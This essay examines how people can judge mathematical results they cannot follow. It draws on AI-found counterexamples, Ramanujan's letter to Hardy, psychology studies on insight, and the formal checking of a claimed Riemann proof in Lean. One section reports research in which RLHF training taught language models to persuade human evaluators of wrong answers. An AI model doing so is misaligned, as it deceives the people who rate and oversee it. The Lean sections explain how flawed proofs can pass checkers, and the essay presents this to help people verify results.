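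Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians each comment on the result. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

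The grid works because of factorisation. Each point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called the Gaussian integers, and among them 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives different points at the same distance from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each additional prime that factors this way doubles the number of choices.

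The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields, and let them grow without limit. A number in such a field has many coordinates, so the whole numbers of the field form a grid in a high-dimensional space. The construction takes a bounded piece of that grid and projects it onto the plane. In the fields the model used, a number that has length 1 in one such projection has length 1 in all of them, so a great many unit steps fit into the bounded piece.

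Erdős used more and more primes within one number system. The new proof instead uses a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems, called fields. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the single prime 101 is enough. As the field grows, 101 splits into more factors, so the number of choices multiplies with every added dimension. Enlarging the field usually cancels this gain, because its numbers lie further apart and factorise less neatly. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of fields in which both effects stay under control. Suppose that each added dimension multiplies the number of points by B and the number of unit pairs by A. If A is larger than B, the number of unit pairs grows as the number of points raised to the power log A / log B, which stays above 1 however many points there are.

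Number theorists already had most of the parts. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument on another problem. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes keep splitting all the way up an infinite sequence of fields. Others had used such sequences to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new step was to let the fields grow in a problem about the flat plane. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this was hard to see because the natural generalisation of Erdős's method to any fixed field gives exactly Erdős's bound. Someone who tried a few fields would conclude that the choice makes no difference.

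The model's proof gave no figure for the exponent, and the simplified version gives about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. With his bound, doubling the guaranteed average number of unit-distance partners takes about 2 × 10²¹ times as many points. With the simplified proof, that multiplier has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. So people understood the idea well enough to improve it almost at once. Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

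### Would people have found the counterexample?

The proof looks like a combination in Boden's sense, because its parts were in the literature. Bloom calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid, and says he was less surprised once he learned this. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof but also credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. These views are compatible, since a combination can be original if nobody was likely to make it.

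Gowers proposes measuring how far a proof lies from what experts know by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proving and disproving the conjecture takes one bit to state, but the hint gives more information to experts who were confident the conjecture was true. If they gave a counterexample a 5% chance, it gives them log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Another hint would point them to the grid, and a further one, which Sawin suggested, to fields of growing size with primes that stay small. Gowers guesses, while admitting that he is speculating wildly, that the whole series is fairly short, and shorter than for the proof with which Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled a related problem about distinct distances. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to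 the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.

Daniel Litt, who checked the original proof, found it clever and natural. It was the first autonomous AI result that excited him for its own sake. He suggests that problems with fairly short solutions can stay open because specialists settle on a wrong belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they do not know. Both reasons fit this case. They concern how mathematicians divide their work and attention, and do not imply any limit on what a human mind can conceive.

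Bloom says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, make a real attempt to disprove the conjecture, have faith in other number fields and know the relevant theory well. Any estimate based on such a list is uncertain, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 500 able mathematicians spent serious time on the problem, one in ten of them tried to disprove the conjecture, one in ten of those turned to number fields, and one in five of those knew the theory. That leaves one person. If only one in fifty tried to disprove it, the expected number falls to 0.2, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

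Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size. He thought of the decisive step, letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and he made no progress. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had worked on it for as long as they later spent on the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them. On her account, people could have found the idea but probably would not have, at least not soon. She made this estimate after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always tempts people to call it obvious.

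Jonathan Keating of Oxford made a similar remark about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis that OpenAI's model proved in October 2026. The weaker form rules out zeros of Riemann's zeta function beyond a fixed boundary, while the full hypothesis puts all the non-trivial zeros on a single line. Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". Of these three explanations, only a lack of mental capacity would support the claim that the proof was beyond people. If they lacked only courage, someone bolder might have found it. The proof was a major achievement even with familiar ingredients. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a human who had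 done it would have earned "an instant Fields Medal". At first glance Keating thought that Claude's proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients", but nobody yet knows whether those are new.

A historian can check that nobody had published a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture before May 2026, but can only estimate whether anyone would have found one. The evidence for such estimates is getting worse. Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." If others stop too, the time a problem goes without a human solution will become weaker evidence about whether people could have solved it.

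## How well do people judge an idea they do not yet understand?

Long before machines produced work that people could not follow, people had to judge such work by other people, and sometimes they judged it well. Early in 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received nine pages of mathematics, mostly formulas without proofs, from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust who earned £20 a year and had no university education. According to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood started going through the letter at about nine in the evening and had decided by midnight that Ramanujan was a genius.

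### Hardy's argument

Hardy at first suspected a fraud. He recognised some of the formulas, and he managed to prove a couple of the integrals himself, with more trouble than he had expected. But the formulas on the last page "defeated me completely", he wrote in a passage quoted by MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews. These were about continued fractions, in which the denominator of a fraction contains another fraction, whose denominator contains another, and so on. One of the continued fractions in the letter is

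1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) · e^(2π/5)

Anyone with a calculator can test this formula, though proving it takes a good deal of theory. The left side, cut off after e^(−4π), comes to 0.99813604, and the right side matches it to all eight digits. A made-up formula would almost never agree that closely by luck.

Hardy concluded that Ramanujan's formulas had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". There is an argument behind this remark. Ramanujan had been right about difficult results that Hardy could check himself, and the remaining formulas were just as precise and even stranger. Someone with no real ability would have made mistakes in the part Hardy could check, so the likeliest explanation of the rest was that Ramanujan knew how to find true formulas.

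Ramanujan might still have stolen the formulas. Hardy thought this unlikely because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". He was comparing base rates. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one unsolicited letter in 100,000 comes from an unknown genius and one in 10 million from a fraud who could produce these formulas. Both would send the same letter, so reading it leaves the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the genius. Ordinary cranks write far more letters than either, but they barely affect the odds because they almost never send formulas like these.

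Hardy was more careful about the individual results. In his reply to Ramanujan, which MacTutor's *8th February* quotes, he divided them into those already known or easily derived, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important. He added that he could not judge their value properly until he had seen some proofs.

### The false formulas in the letter

Some of Ramanujan's results were false. He wrote that he could give the number of primes below any number with a negligible error. In his Royal Society obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, Hardy called this work "definitely wrong". Ramanujan had found the largest terms of the correct formulas, but his approximations were much less accurate than he believed. Hardy described Ramanujan's theory as what the subject might be "if the Zeta-function had no complex zeros". The Riemann Hypothesis is about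 these zeros.

Ramanujan arrived at his results, right and wrong, by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction from examples, and could not explain coherently how he did it. His wrong results show that a person could have the imagination to invent such results even when they were false.

Another formula in the letter is a good example of how a false result can survive checking. Expanding 1 / (1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) gives the series 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …. Ramanujan claimed that the number in front of xⁿ is always the whole number nearest to

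(1/4n) · (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n))

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from powers of e. The formula gives the right number for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 it gives about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the correct number is 7,336. In the obituary Hardy called the claim "quite untrue", though extremely interesting.

A mistake in an exact formula, such as the one for the continued fraction, would normally show up in the first few digits, but an approximation can be excellent for small numbers and fail for larger ones that nobody has tried. Hardy's argument was therefore much stronger for the exact formulas than for the claims about primes.

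How strange a claim looked was a poor guide to whether it was right. In his second letter to Hardy, Ramanujan explained why he was reluctant to describe his methods. He wrote that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … came to −1/12, and that on hearing this Hardy would "at once point out to me the lunatic asylum". He asked Hardy to verify the results instead and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that the method might have some truth in it. Mathematicians today accept the equation if "sum" has a suitably extended meaning, whereas Ramanujan's claim about primes was false even though it looked sensible.

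### Galois and his referees

In 1831, at 19, Évariste Galois submitted a memoir on which equations have solutions that can be written with ordinary arithmetic and roots to the French Academy of Sciences. The referees, Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix, reported that the argument was not clear or complete enough for them to judge. They also objected that Galois's criterion gave no practical way to tell, from the numbers in an equation, whether it had such a solution. The Academy rejected the memoir, and Galois died after a duel the following year. Joseph Liouville published the memoir in 1846, and it became one of the foundations of modern algebra.

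The referees reasonably asked Galois for a fuller account and did not claim that he was wrong. But the outcome was bad, partly because of what he gave them to check. He had sent a general theory, which a reader had to follow before getting much out of it, whereas Ramanujan had sent dozens of formulas, many of which a reader could prove or test separately. People may therefore overlook a correct idea because it doesn't come with parts they can test.

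### How reliable is a sudden insight?

When people cannot check an idea, they often go by whether it feels right. This feeling has some value, at least for solutions they find themselves. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments with short puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, participants saw the words "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and had to find a word that goes with all three ("apple"). In another, they had to identify the object in a scrambled picture. They had 15 or 16 seconds to answer, and then reported whether the solution had come suddenly or they had worked it out step by step.

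Sudden answers were right more often, and *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same pattern for three word tasks. The figures for Salvi and colleagues come from Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, a Drexel University press release.

| Task | Source | Sudden answers correct | Worked-out answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
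| Three-word puzzles | Salvi and colleagues | 94% | 78% |
| Scrambled pictures | Salvi and colleagues | 78% | 42% |
| Three-word puzzles | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond word task | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond word task | *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* | 63% | 34% |

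Some of the difference comes from guessing. People who were working a puzzle out tended to guess as time ran short, while people who relied on insight tended not to answer until they had a solution. On the word puzzles, 34% of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers. Insight also varies a great deal in how reliable it is. For the same type of word puzzle, sudden answers were right 94% of the time in one study and 63% in the other, and on the TriBond task most sudden answers were wrong.

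Insight may also be more reliable on these puzzles than on unfamiliar ideas. As soon as "apple" comes to mind, the solver can try it against all three words, so the feeling of certainty may partly come from a quick check, which isn't possible with a 900-page proof.

Researchers can produce false insights on purpose. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) gave 150 psychology students lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then asked them to solve anagrams. One anagram in each set was a trap. After the gardening list, for example, students saw the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". They reported an aha moment for a wrong answer on 37% of the trials with a trap, compared with 7% to 9% for the other anagrams. They rated the false insights slightly weaker than the true ones, at 5.8 against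 6.1 on a ten-point scale, but the difference is too small to be much help in telling them apart.

A feeling of insight can also make people more inclined to believe a claim they did not work out. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people factual statements together with anagrams. People rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had solved its anagram, even when the statement was false. The effect was larger, about 0.6 standard deviations, when they reported an aha moment.

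The follow-up *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) used claims that nobody can easily prove or disprove. Participants read a sentence such as "Free will is a powerful ____", unscrambled "oinliusl" to complete it, and rated its truth from 1 to 12. Ratings averaged 7.2 when people had an aha moment and 6.4 when they did not, and a second sample gave almost the same result.

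In this comparison, belief may be causing the aha moment, since a person who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the word more easily. A second experiment partly addresses this by assigning people at random. One group solved the anagram as part of the sentence, and their ratings averaged 6.9. Another group solved it separately and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim, and their ratings averaged 6.0. The result supports an effect of timing, though completing the sentence oneself might make the claim more convincing even without an aha moment.

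An explanation of a machine's result can give readers several small insights without establishing the result. A reader who works out why one lemma holds has learned something about the lemma, but may also feel more satisfied with the theorem, which could still be false.

### Mistaking obscurity for depth

The commentators who laughed at move 37 took their surprise as a sign that AlphaGo had made a mistake. People can also make the opposite error and take their failure to understand something as a sign that it is deep. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) explains that readers normally count obscure writing as a fault, but if they already regard the author as an authority, they assume the writing is worth understanding. Their admiration then adds to the author's reputation, which gives the next reader more reason to blame themselves for not understanding. Sperber argues that this can become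 a runaway process across a whole population.

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound sentences were when they had no intended meaning and no author's reputation behind them. The sentences came from websites that randomly string buzzwords together in grammatical form, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". In the first study, 279 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and every sentence averaged above 2.

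Some students were probably being charitable, because they had been asked to think about what each statement might mean and the scale had no option for "meaningless". About a third also failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, although excluding them gave similar results. Students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did students with larger vocabularies (−0.37). These correlations are modest, so neither skill reliably protects people from being impressed by such sentences.

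Hardy's case differs from both of these because the formulas that impressed him, though he didn't understand them, were precise enough to be shown wrong, and some had already passed a test. "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" makes no claim that anyone could test. It is therefore useful to ask what would count against an obscure idea. If there is no answer, failing to understand the idea is no reason to think well of it.

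### Novel ideas that did not work as well

Experts can misjudge an idea even when it is in their own field and written in plain language. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed these alongside proposals from a language model, without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible but more novel, by a margin in novelty that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

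The same team then tested whether the ideas led to good research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a four-page paper on it. Expert reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

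The ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so the human ideas are unlikely to have done better because stronger researchers chose them. A more likely explanation is that it is easier to tell from a proposal whether an idea is new than whether it will work. An idea can look new to an expert because nobody has thought of it, or because the people who did saw that it wouldn't work and never wrote it down.

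The study covered only 43 projects, and the ideas came from models that are now about two years old. It is therefore weak evidence about the ideas of current systems, which have since produced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. It is better evidence about how well reviewers judge ideas. Their ratings poorly predicted how the projects would turn out once someone carried them out, even though the reviewers had the right expertise and understood every word of the proposals.

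### Training machines to convince people

A language model may also learn to exploit its judges. Companies often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to rate the model's answers, train a second network to predict those ratings, and adjust the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This rewards answers that people would approve of, which are not always correct.

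Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this using questions and programming problems whose right answers they knew. They found that training with an imperfect reward taught the model to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. If two wrong answers differ only in how convincing they are, the more convincing one gets a higher rating, so training makes answers like it more common.

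The team then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which gave the model credit only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the training had not improved the model's explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

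So people can find incorrect reasoning convincing or correct reasoning unconvincing. AlphaProof resembles the model with the perfect reward, because its reward comes from a proof checker and doesn't favour proofs that people find clear. An unconvincing explanation from such a system is therefore only weak evidence that its result is wrong.

Terence Tao made a similar point about fluency when he remarked that AI has broken the link between bad mathematics and bad writing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of sound papers used to be well written, but only 20% of unsound ones were. Good writing then multiplied the odds that a paper was sound by four. If authors now use AI to polish their papers, and 95% of both kinds are well written, good writing no longer changes the odds, even when the text is exactly what a reader might have seen before.

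### AI against champion debaters

Recent experiments on persuasion suggest that a fluent machine may be hard to resist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI.

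Human persuaders moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

Policy opinions can't be checked the way proofs can, and a change of mind about policy need not be a mistake. But the AI and the debaters argued for the same positions, so the AI cannot have won because its positions were true more often. It may have offered better evidence. It also wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

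That result makes the quantity of information the most likely source of the advantage. One finding fits this explanation less well. After practising, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims per conversation but became only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be chance. But that was only about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which may have been too few to matter much.

The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). Someone reading a machine's explanation of a new theorem will often know much less about it than a voter knows about government policy, and will have far fewer facts to argue back with. But the reader can stop and check a step, which few people do in a 15-minute chat.

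### How much does it help to check a few parts?

Hardy checked the parts he could and extended some trust to the rest. How much trust this justifies depends on how the parts are related. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 separate claims, and an expert checks ten at random and finds them all correct. If 26% of the claims were false, all ten would be true only about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The expert can therefore be fairly confident that less than about a quarter of the claims are false. After a hundred checks without an error, that limit falls to about 3%.

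This reasoning works only if the results to check are chosen at random, but experts tend to check whatever is easiest. In Ramanujan's letter, the exact formulas were easier to test, while the errors in his work on primes appeared only with large numbers or a better theory. Someone who had tested only the easy formulas would have trusted the rest too much. The source may also choose what to show, as when a company announces its model's ten best results.

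Even a random sample is a much weaker check on a long proof than on a list of separate claims, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. If a 200-step proof has one false step, an expert who checks 20 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

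## How can a result be checked by people who cannot follow it?

A judge doesn't need to sample the steps of an argument if the result comes with a short certificate, or if a computer can check every step.

### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists define a class of problems, called NP, by the existence of certificates like the factor 83 for 8,051. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

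Suppose a driver wants to know whether any round trip through 50 towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible trips, too many to try. But if someone produces a short enough route, the driver can confirm its length by adding up 50 distances.

The definition covers only "yes" answers. If every route is too long, nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always prove it. Conjectures about infinitely many cases are similar, in that one counterexample refutes them but no number of favourable examples proves them. A single zero in the wrong place would disprove the Riemann Hypothesis, and people could confirm that zero by numerical calculation, but a proof of the hypothesis has to cover every zero.

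### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a certificate short enough for a social media post disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form to 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new one by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map keeps nearby points apart, so some function undoes it locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere (stated exactly in What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

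With one coordinate, a polynomial whose slope is always 2 must be 2x plus a constant, so subtracting the constant and then halving undoes it.

Levent Alpöge, who announced the Riemann proof four months later, posted a map with three coordinates on 20 July (some reports say 19 July). Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces it. The map sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), where

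a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To see that nothing undoes this map everywhere, a reader can put in two different points. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term except z vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

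c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points give the same output. An inverse would have to send that output back to both points, so the map has no inverse. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that gives the same output.

The reader must also confirm that the determinant is constant. It combines nine slopes, one for each pairing of an output with an input. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls the calculation "a tedious but simple calculus exercise". Along the line where x = 1 and y = 0, for example, the slopes are

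| Output | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3z | 1 |
| b | 3z | 1 + 6z | 3 |
| c | 2 − 3z | −3 | −1 |

In the determinant of this table, every term containing z cancels, leaving −2. The determinant is also −2 everywhere else, though the algebra is longer. A reader who distrusts their algebra can instead calculate the determinant at random points. It is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so by a standard result, if it were not −2 everywhere, it could equal −2 at no more than 1.4% of the points with whole-number coordinates from 1 to 1,000. The chance of getting −2 at three random points from that set would then be less than three in a million.

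Anyone who has a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and two points that it sends to the same place, can check it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) cites an older theorem that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two points to the same place, so every counterexample must have two such points. Finding the map was the hard part because, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, it is easy to write down maps that send two points to the same place, and also maps with a constant determinant, but hard to get both at once.

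Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Nobody had to trust any of them, because the map could be checked independently. On the day of the post, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map with Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the map works, so Terence Tao published his "digestion" of it the next day to explain that. The conjecture remains open for maps with two coordinates.

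### How Lean checks a step

A claim about every zero of the zeta function has no certificate as short as Alpöge's map. In November he released a formal proof, which is also a certificate but can be extremely long.

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text. Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of it as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares that type with the statement.

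Suppose the library already contains a proof, called A, that n < n + 1 for every whole number n. Someone submits "A applied to 5" as a proof that 5 < 6. The kernel looks up A, confirms that 5 is a whole number, and puts 5 in place of n, which gives 5 < 5 + 1. It computes 5 + 1 to get 5 < 6, and accepts the proof because this matches the submitted statement. If someone submitted the same object as a proof that 5 < 4, the kernel would reject it because the statements would not match.

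Another rule handles implications. If B is a proof that P implies Q, and C is a proof of P, then "B applied to C" is a proof of Q. A long proof contains an enormous number of such applications, but the kernel never has to judge whether an argument is plausible.

People and AI systems usually write commands that search for these objects instead of writing them directly. The search method doesn't have to be reliable, and can even be a language model, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. An author can still leave a gap by writing the word "sorry" in place of a proof, or assume a statement as an axiom, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem before relying on it.

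Mathematicians were already using Lean on proofs they did not fully understand before AI systems wrote much of the Lean code. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his theorems. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it.

### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

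Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who helps to maintain Mathlib, now confirms some results without reading the written argument. His Xena Project post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) describes a case from July. A colleague told him that an AI model had answered a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which are geometric relatives of groups. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the problem, refused to read the 12-page write-up and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, another model had produced one that was 1,076 lines long.

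He first scanned the file for commands that could damage his computer, since Lean is a programming language and can run them. He then checked that the theorem used only Mathlib concepts, that it said a counterexample exists, and that the code compiled. These three checks took him less than five minutes, after which he knew the result was true.

On 12 November, eight days before the Riemann announcement, Buzzard published a fuller list of questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

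1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A correct formal proof can prove less than a reader expects. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a Lean version of the AI counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. He found that it proved only that the counterexample follows from a theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the usual axioms. His model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as in Mathlib, which had taken people nine years to write.

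Kernel bugs are also a realistic worry. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the proof got past the two programs because of unrelated bugs.

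Hindustan Times describes cross-checking as a safeguard because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is generally right, but Lean's release notes describe another bug that the kernel and nanoda did share. The developers fixed both bugs, and Kumar's proof would not have passed an up-to-date nanoda. Agreement between checkers is therefore strong evidence only if the checkers are up to date and their developers did not make the same mistakes.

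### The Riemann proof

Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A four-page statement came with it, but no written proof. An earlier attempt by Claude had produced a lesser result about the zeta function, which Anthropic says Alpöge examined with his colleague Ralph Furman. By Alpöge's timeline, the work that led to the full proof began on 6 October. He and Claude made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November and reached the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, the next day.

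The newsletter thezvi reproduces long passages of the statement. Alpöge writes that he guided Claude to the right approach by combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann Hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so if a polynomial of degree D vanishes m times at each point, there are at most D/m points.

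Mathematicians detect repeated vanishing by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says the solution was to imitate repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts to control a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

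IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had not mastered some of the mathematics, particularly automorphic forms of higher rank. So even the person who announced the proof could not vouch for all of it from his own understanding. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results from that day. After a very early look, Tao thought it drew on the full power of two large areas of modern number theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

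### How the communities checked it

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

The theorem in Alpöge's code is a definition that Mathlib already contained. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year and a half earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. In words, the hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except for any at 1 or at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the definition excludes that point.

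Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a detailed log of his own checks, also looked at whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible test because a mistake in the definition would probably make some of those derivations fail.

By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. They had all obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof and no commands a computer could run. Most of the later checks used this file, so malicious code hidden in 17 million lines could not have interfered with those checks.

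Confirming that the code proves Mathlib's statement took more care. In a library of this size, an author could redefine a familiar term so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann Hypothesis but means something trivial. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. This statement matched Alpöge's theorem when checked with two independent tools, comparator and con-leche. Comparator also rejects proofs that rely on axioms outside a permitted list. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the hypothesis through an added axiom.

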